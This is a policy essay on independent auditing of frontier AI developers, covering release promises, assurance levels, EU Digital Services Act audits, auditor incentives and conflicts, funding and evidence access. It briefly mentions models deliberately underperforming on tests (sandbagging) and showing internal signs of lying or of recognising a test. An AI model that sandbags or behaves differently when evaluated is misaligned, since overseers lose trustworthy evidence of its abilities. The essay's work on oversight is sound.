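"From 1 January 2027, we will run an agreed set of 100 hacking tasks on every new or further trained model, with its safeguards off. We will finish no more than 30 days before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, and will not train it further in between. If it completes 20 or more tasks, nobody outside that team may use it until an outside group has spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards without finding a general way round them. We will keep the test logs, a digital fingerprint of the tested version and the signed decision for five years."

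| Point to settle | Original promise | Rewritten promise | Evidence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "New models", where appropriate | Every new or further trained model | A full list of training runs |
| When | Before "release" | Within 30 days before wider use, including use by staff | Dated test logs and access records |
| Which version | Not stated | The version people will use, tested with safeguards off | Matching digital fingerprints |
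| What result matters | Not stated | 20 or more of 100 tasks | Complete results, including failed and repeated runs |
| What follows | Not stated | No wider use until the safeguards survive 200 hours of attack | The outside group's report and the signed decision |

The company would probably want an exemption for minor updates, which is reasonable as long as the promise defines "minor". It could also let a named executive depart from the rule in unexpected cases, provided the executive records the reasons and sends them to the auditor before anyone uses the model.

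Even under the better promise, 20 tasks may not be a safe limit, and a fixed test can be gamed. The company might train the model on the tasks, or the model might deliberately do badly (called sandbagging). Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to train on auditors' tests without consent. They also suggest planting marker data in the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them.

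### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Auditors in other industries distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and typically reports that it found nothing to suggest that the company's claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence and allows the auditor to state that the claim is right or that the company complied, with a high degree of confidence but no guarantee.

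Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier companies. Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | No glaring fault in that system, if the company's account is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
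| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, decision records, staff from several departments | Practices match policies in the areas sampled; can expose negligence, but not careful concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any decision or process, continuous monitoring | Most concealment would come to light, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
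| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027, but only with heavy investment. The best practice they had seen was at AAL-1, which they admit would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed seems to have gone somewhat further, but it covered one question, and AAL-2 requires a broader examination of the company.

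The scale has a drawback for anyone writing a contract, because it combines how broad an audit is with how confident its conclusions are. A regulator might want near certainty about something narrow, such as whether the tested model is the one on sale, without paying for a multi-year study of the whole company. A contract would be clearer if it stated the required confidence separately for each claim. A high level of assurance also can't make up for a poor standard. If the standard only requires a company to test its models "where appropriate", an auditor with complete access could be very confident that the company complied, but that finding would mean little.

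### The first audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU has already tried compulsory audits without settled standards. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The first 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon, published their reports in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations for the auditors to assess.

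Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

For each obligation, the auditor could give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, a negative opinion, or a disclaimer, meaning it could not reach a conclusion. The EU's detailed rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, require reasonable assurance for either kind of positive opinion. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, reports that every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall result, although on average they met more than 85% of the requirements. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) instead describes the overall result for AliExpress,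 Facebook and Instagram as a disclaimer or no opinion. When nearly every service fails, readers can learn little from the overall result about which platform is worse.

In the second round, in late 2025, individual opinions improved but the overall verdicts barely changed. KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages apparently exclude disclaimers, since each year's figures add up to 100% once positive opinions with comments are included. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative overall verdicts, one positive with comments for Snapchat, and one fully positive for the pornography site Stripchat.

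#### Where auditors reached no conclusion

Nine of the first 19 services received several disclaimers. Most of the best-known disclaimers arose from ongoing European Commission investigations and had little to do with missing benchmarks. Auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the wider risks they pose to society, saying that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook because of the Commission's investigation. He sees no legal basis for doing so, and the gaps fell where scrutiny was most useful.

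The clearest case of a missing benchmark is a minor one from the audit of Zalando, an online shop. The auditor gave a disclaimer on a duty involving out-of-court dispute bodies because the Commission had not yet published the official list of them. According to KPMG, other auditors facing the same gap declared similar duties out of scope or gave a positive opinion.

More often, auditors without a benchmark used the client's. In its report on YouTube, Google makes management responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". EY agreed in its contract with Meta to give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY called Meta's reading of the law inadequate.

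The effect is easiest to see in the rule against showing minors advertising based on their personal profiles, which applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first reports. Meta passed audits in which reasonable certainty meant the age the user had stated, so a child who claimed to be an adult would count as one. YouTube also passed. Its auditors said they had validated its method of telling minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures.

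An auditor's candour could even count against the platform. KPMG wrote that it lacked the evidence to tell whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. They read only the public versions of four reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. But Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) also found that platforms and auditors had defined the same terms differently. For Snap, "directly and easily accessible" settings could mean tools available to all users, while Pinterest's definition required a pop-up and a single click.

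#### What critics and defenders make of them

Albert and Holznagel both think the auditors checked paperwork when they should have judged substance. On the wider risks to society, auditors mostly confirmed that a platform had a documented process, and they advised writing clearer policies. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also said they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which are the source of many of those risks.

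FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor could do more under the same law. FTI gave opinions despite an open investigation and found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations and advertising affected the risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired a new auditor, BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. But FTI was not always stricter. Scott notes that it found X compliant on giving researchers access to data after the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

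The defenders have a reasonable case too. Scott calls the reports the most comprehensive independent analysis of the platforms so far and a baseline for later years. Auditors found that Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content, and that Apple had been slow to remove apps whose developers failed its verification. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 reports, argues that the discrepancies auditors uncovered show why compulsory disclosure needs outside checking. Even the borrowed benchmarks had some value once they were public, because readers learned, for example, that Facebook takes "timely" handling of certain complaints to mean 72 hours.

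Auditors also dispute that setting the standard is their job. Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm, argues that the Commission or an independent body should set common criteria, and that until then auditors should use the platform's own. Holznagel replies that the law is the standard and that nobody can judge compliance without interpreting it. He accepts that auditors would then sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks this would help clarify what the law requires. His answer is better for a regulator who wants to learn, but it gives auditors good reason to fear being sued. A drafter can reduce that fear by having a public body publish minimum criteria and by requiring auditors to say where they think the company's definitions are too weak.

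### Whether standards have to come first

Some people conclude from this that compulsory audits should wait. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, the industry group TechNet called compulsory third-party audits premature. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, said that mature and accepted standards for bias and fairness did not yet exist, and warned that audits could be burdensome and deepen mistrust. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) acknowledged these arguments but held that requirements, where warranted, check false claims and encourage better evaluation. NTIA thought the costs were manageable, for example if a central board developed the standards so that companies and auditors didn't each have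 to pay to do so.

The comments concerned AI in general, and cost is a weaker objection for the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. The lack of standards is still a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier evaluations, with topics including conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. But they say no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for judging frontier systems themselves.

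How much this objection matters depends on the question the auditor has to answer. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a company tested a model before releasing it, or whether its published figures match its records. The DSA auditors caught Meta's misreported numbers without one. Testing whether safeguards work is harder, but an auditor can report which attacks it tried and what happened. The objection is strongest when an auditor declares the remaining risk acceptable, because an official pass could give the public confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

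Waiting for standards would also let companies go on making claims that nobody checks. But experience with the DSA gives little reason to think that audits will produce good standards by themselves. In the second round of audits, Google still made its own management responsible for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks, this time for its app store, Google Play. A sensible compromise would be to start by auditing factual claims and promises, give a named body a deadline for writing criteria on safeguards, and hold back any overall verdict on safety until those criteria exist. The criteria would need regular revision because, as Solarova and colleagues warn, rigid standards can't keep up with changing algorithms.

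### Annual audits of models that change within weeks

A yearly audit seems too slow for companies that may change their models several times between reports. Solarova and colleagues describe a similar problem with social media, where a TikTok feature that explained recommendations disappeared before researchers had finished writing about it.

The problem is worst for conclusions about how a system behaves on one day. An annual audit is much better suited to examining the company's conduct over the whole year. The auditor can pick models without warning from a list of all those the company put into use, and check whether each went through the promised tests. This works only if the company has kept the records and the tested versions, so the audit rules must require this in advance. A yearly review can't stop a dangerous release, but it can show whether the company's release process deserves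 trust.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits according to what is changing. Auditors would review major training runs, releases and incidents when they happen, and examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Automated monitoring would check for changes in the live system, such as a loosened filter.

It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to trigger a review, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement yet. If the law leaves this open, the company will decide while trying to meet a launch date. The law could instead list changes that always trigger a review, such as further training, a new ability to act on outside systems or the removal of a safeguard. It could also require the company to log all other changes so that the auditor can challenge its choices later.

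## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

A precise standard and good records are of little use if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds. In most industries the audited company picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even when nobody asks it to be. It can usually do this without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the client's reading of a vague term, calling a serious fault an area for improvement, or ending its inquiries once it has enough evidence for a pass.

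### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an auditor charges a frontier developer $1 million a year, of which $300,000 is profit, and has just found a serious fault. The chance that the company will hire it again is 30% if it reports the fault plainly and 90% if it softens the report. Softening the report therefore raises the auditor's expected profit from another year's work by $180,000 (60% of $300,000).

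The risk is that someone exposes the softened report. Say there is a 2% chance of this, and it would cost the auditor $3 million in fines and lost clients. The average cost is then only $60,000, so the auditor comes out $120,000 ahead by softening. In general, softening pays when:

(chance of renewal after a soft report − chance of renewal after a plain report) × value of renewal > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

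Higher fines alone would not make honest reporting more profitable for a small evaluator. With a 2% chance of exposure, being caught would have to cost it more than $9 million, and it doesn't have that much to lose. A regulator could instead remove the gain from softening a report by assigning the auditor and ignoring its verdict when deciding whether to renew it. Or a different team could repeat part of one audit in five, without warning. If that team caught half of the softened reports it checked, the total chance of exposure would rise to about 12%.

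| Who chooses the auditor | Re-checks | Average gain from softening | Average cost of exposure | Net result of softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | $180,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 gain |
| Company | One audit in five | $180,000 | $360,000 | $180,000 loss |
| Regulator | None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 loss |
| Regulator | One audit in five | $0 | $360,000 | $360,000 loss |

Either assigning the auditor or re-checking its work seems to be enough here, but each can fail without the other. If nobody checks an assigned auditor, it could skip $200,000 worth of testing when exposure would cost it $60,000 on average, or accept a favour from the company worth more than that average cost. Re-checks alone work only while the company's business is worth fairly little to the auditor. If the company also buys consulting that brings the auditor $1 million a year in profit, renewal is worth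 $1.3 million and the auditor gains $780,000 by softening its findings, more than twice the average cost of exposure.

The figures are invented, and few auditors would make this calculation. Some psychologists think the bias is mostly unconscious, and that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this fully explained the bias, changing the incentives would achieve little.

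### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required many plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, and some auditors were probably not taking the readings at all.

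Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 plants, randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
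- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

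Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. Changing the auditors' incentives also reduced whatever unconscious bias they had. Even so, 39% of the particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

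About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few comparison plants had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

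The regulator's penalties probably explain why honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up. The regulator used its harshest responses, threatening closure or having a plant's power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so nobody knows which of them produced the results, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. A fixed fee from a pool doesn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent readings. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began, which hints that paying for accuracy helped. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for all these plants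 at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a law would work if it assigned auditors but left out the re-checks.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. The reform lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and re-checkers might have started to collude had it continued.

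A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers, but a frontier AI audit includes judgements on which two honest teams might differ, such as whether a company's managers took a warning seriously. Re-checks would work best on the parts that another team can repeat, such as running the same tests on a stored copy of the model or drawing a fresh sample of release decisions. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and at least 34 audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more evaluators. Assigning auditors by lot would therefore have few possible outcomes, though it would still take the choice away from the company.

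### Factories and bond ratings

Studies of audit markets outside Gujarat have found similar results. Many consumer brands rely on auditors to look for child labour, dangerous buildings and unpaid overtime in their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team was all male, had less experience or training, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

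The study was observational, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the findings suggest that changing who pays would leave other problems in place. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, and a badly trained one may miss things.

Familiarity with a company also has advantages. Duflo and colleagues point out that it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator similarly has to learn a company's tools, records and staff before it can tell what is unusual. A fixed term of about three years, after which different people lead the work, would be a reasonable compromise.

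Duflo and colleagues cite research on two bond-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies that issued the bonds and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the issuers probably had more business at stake. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes made in bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

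### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, following a complaint from Enron, Andersen removed Carl Bass from any role in the audit. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

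Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies in 2002. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Fees may not fully explain why Andersen approved the accounts, since its auditors may also have misunderstood some of the partnerships or believed what Enron told them. But the case exposes a weakness in the common safeguard of limiting how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm would easily have met such a limit. The Houston partners who ran the account depended on Enron's fees far more than the firm did. A limit should therefore also apply to the office or team that does the work, and should count consulting fees.

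### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the act moved the choice from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year, the firm cannot continue as auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not agree.

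The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. A levy, mostly on public companies, pays for it. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with those in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These are indirect measures of audit quality, and the countries that refused inspections may have differed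 in other ways.

But inspections have not made audits reliable. After 20 years of inspections, PCAOB staff still found that in about 40% of the audits they inspected in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors often pick risky ones, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct.

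PCAOB inspectors mainly read the auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. Reading files catches an auditor that skipped a step, but is less likely to catch one that followed every step but missed the problem. An inspector of AI audits should therefore repeat some of the tests. It should also keep secret which audits it plans to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that partly concerned leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists through former PCAOB staff it had hired, and KPMG partners used them to revise their files before the inspectors arrived.

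Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They don't think the sector should wait for this body, and suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers start by funding public assessments of how good the existing auditors are.

### Evaluators who need to be let back in

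Some AI evaluators take no money from the companies they assess, but they can still lose access by being blunt. Their work depends on seeing unreleased models, and the company decides whether they will see the next one. For these evaluators, the value of renewal in the formula above would be the value of continued access. Access could matter more than a fee to a small nonprofit, since its publications, donor support and ability to hire all depend on it.

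California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure and add that press coverage of safety problems can worsen it by tempting evaluators to soften their criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without a company's approval risk losing access or facing legal threats.

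None of this shows how often evaluators hold back. Some do criticize the companies they review. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. But readers see only what an evaluator published, so they can't tell whether it was softened. The best protection is a right of access that lasts for a fixed term and that the company can't end because of an unwelcome finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, partly because a company could otherwise restrict access once a review is under way.

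Having several evaluators also helps. The open letter on standards, signed by researchers and evaluators, suggests that companies give multiple groups the same access as their own safety staff. A company would then gain less by dropping its harshest critic, and a lenient group would risk embarrassment if another reported a fault it had left out.

### Shares, former colleagues and other ties

Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in a frontier company, often because they used to work there. An assessor with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a damning report cut the price by 5%. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Index funds are harder to deal with because they may include a small stake in the audited company. Shares in private companies are also harder,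 because a former employee may be unable to sell them at short notice.

Conflicts of interest can arise when staff move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who has just left a company may be judging decisions that they or their friends made there. An auditor who hopes to work there next year may not want to offend a future boss, and the job may be tempting because AI companies can usually pay far more than a nonprofit can. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between the two jobs, which Brundage and colleagues want to apply to moves in both directions. If a long period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit.

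An assessor may also have helped build what it assesses. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then reviews them. She adds that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without saying how to handle such conflicts. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but Andersen's consulting raised the same problem. The simplest rule is that nobody may audit a control they designed, sold or advised on.

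Financial ties are the easiest to find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator whose staff and donors believe that AI may kill everyone could interpret ambiguous evidence too pessimistically, and one that thinks such fears are silly could interpret it too optimistically. Rules can't ban opinions, but requiring auditors to publish their methods, and to let the company's factual objections appear alongside the findings, would at least help readers notice a slant.

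### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, has the most developed rules for AI evaluators. Eight organisations founded the forum in December 2025, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and AVERI, where Brundage works. Under AEF-1, evaluators' pay must not depend on their results, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

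SecureBio says that, in applying the standard, it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others, and it discloses which in every public report. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. A developer sees the report before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not remove results because they are unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

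These are good rules, and a contract could adopt most of them unchanged. But evaluators wrote them for themselves, and a reader can't judge from forum membership how free an evaluator was in a particular case. METR, a founding member, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rules also leave the developer free to choose its auditor. A developer can respect all of SecureBio's conditions, receive a harsh report and hire someone else next time. An auditor that reports a serious fault can still lose the client, even if its dependence on that client is disclosed. Disclosure changes the auditor's incentive only if a customer or regulator acts on it, for example by refusing to accept a report from an auditor that depends too heavily on one company.

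Other industries often consider an audit firm too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers looking for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They also suggest that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI, which would reduce their dependence on any one developer without raising the limit.

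### Who should pay, and who should choose

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most AI assessment today. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor competing for contracts from the companies it assesses may end up rubber-stamping. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well any of them work. They call for urgent research on these alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

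| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Simple, and needs no new institution | The auditor may lose the client if it reports a serious fault |
| All frontier developers, through a compulsory levy | No company can withhold money from an auditor it dislikes | Needs a law, and a body that spends the money well |
| A common pool with voluntary contributions | Could start without a new law | A company can leave or cut its contribution, and contributors may control the pool |
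| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates a risk they cover | They have little reason to care about harm their policies exclude |

A levy need not be large. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million from a company at the Illinois act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. That is the lower end of the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, and a larger company could pay for the same audit with a much smaller percentage.

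Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool called the AI Assessment Fund, initially funded through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Siegel-Singh would have governments contribute as well as companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. A pool makes an auditor less dependent on any one company, but if an industry body ran it, auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole. An auditor whose findings led to costly rules for every developer might not receive another grant. People from outside the industry should therefore hold most seats on the body that awards the money, and companies should commit their contributions for several years.

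Brundage and colleagues are most hopeful about having insurers or regulators pay for audits. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely it is. But an insurance policy has a payout limit, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than the policy covers. An insurer might therefore sensibly pay for a careful audit of the risk of customer data leaks and spend very little on auditing the risk of a biological attack.

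Changing who chooses the auditor matters more than changing who pays. Suppose a levy pays the whole fee, but the company still picks the auditor each year. In the worked example, a plain report would still cut the auditor's chance of renewal from 90% to 30%, so the auditor would gain as much as before by softening it. Now suppose the company pays a fixed fee that it can't withhold, but a regulator chooses the auditor. The auditor then loses nothing by displeasing the company. A drafter who can win only one of these reforms should take the choice of auditor away from the company. Re-checks would still be necessary, because an assigned auditor may be lazy.

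Letting a regulator choose the auditor also has risks. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals might appoint lenient auditors, and one that is in a dispute with a company might appoint hostile ones. Officials may also not know which auditors are competent. A lottery among accredited auditors with the right skills would make favouritism harder. The company could object on stated grounds, such as a security risk or the auditor's work for a rival, and the regulator would publish its decision.

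If lawmakers won't go that far, the company could choose an auditor from an approved list for a fixed three-year term and need the regulator's consent to dismiss it early. Without that consent, the company could replace an auditor over a bad report only once every three years. The regulator should also ask for reasons whenever a company changes auditors after an unfavourable report, as X did under the Digital Services Act, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the change was justified.

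### Too few experts

The most serious objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Banning anyone who owns shares in a frontier company, recently worked for one or might soon do so would shrink this group considerably. An auditor who is independent but doesn't understand the model is also of no use, and is easier to fool.

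Experience in finance is only partly reassuring about rules that shrink the pool of auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They had done worse audits than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. But those firms seem to have left because they were bad at auditing or didn't want inspectors to see their work. A rule against hiring a company's former employees to audit it would exclude people for knowing the company from the inside, and they may be among the best auditors available.

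Conflict-of-interest rules can be stricter for some roles than for others. Whoever decides the scope, settles disagreements and signs the conclusion should have no shares in the company, no recent job there and no consulting contract with it. These tasks need judgement and some technical knowledge, but not always the rarest skills. A specialist who knows how to get dangerous biological information out of a model could be a former employee, as long as the report discloses this and someone without such ties checks the work. An accounting firm could lead the audit and hire evaluators for the technical parts.

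One risk of this arrangement is that a respectable lead auditor merely lends its name to a report written by specialists with conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues don't consider this a decisive objection, because it could happen under any rules. They also cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. The audit report could also state who reached each main conclusion.

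The shortage also stems partly from a lack of money and time. Steady funding from a levy would let evaluators train people and pay salaries somewhat closer to those at AI companies. A law could phase in its requirements as the number of auditors grows, beginning with the largest developers. In the meantime, it could allow exceptions to the independence rules, provided that each one appears with its reason at the front of the audit report and the power to grant exceptions expires on a fixed date.

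## Giving the auditor access to evidence

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can judge only what it sees, and a frontier company holds nearly all the evidence about itself. But METR has assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement, because anyone can download their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own servers, so an auditor sees only what the company chooses to show or must show under a contract or law.

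Existing rules leave much of the auditor's access undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" technical access. A company and an auditor could argue about the meaning of either word until after the launch date, so a drafter needs to name the evidence the auditor will get.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

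A language model turns a prompt into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The resulting text is its output. The numbers the layers compute are its activations, which change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed. Companies also keep many records about each model and how people use it.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
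|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Whether the model gives dangerous help, with safeguards on or off | Behaviour that none of the test prompts triggers |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Activations | Internal signs of lying, or of recognising a test | Signs that the auditor's tools can't detect |
| Weights, with permission to train the model further | Abilities that the model's refusals normally hide | How the company uses the model in practice |
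| Training records | Dangerous topics in the data, or training on the auditor's own tests | What the model actually learned from the data |
| Logs | What the model and its users did, including staff | Activity that nobody logged, or entries that someone altered |
| Documents | Which tests the company ran and who approved the release | Decisions that people made in conversation |
| Staff interviews | Warnings that never reached the files | What people forget or are afraid to mention |

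In the earlier example, a company promises to keep a new model within the testing team if it completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The model's outputs show how many tasks it completed. Access logs show whether other staff were already using it, and the signed decision shows who allowed that. If the first run scored 23 and a manager asked for another, the auditor will probably learn this only from an interview, and can then look for the first run in the computing records. For such interviews to work, the auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

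### Why outputs alone are not enough

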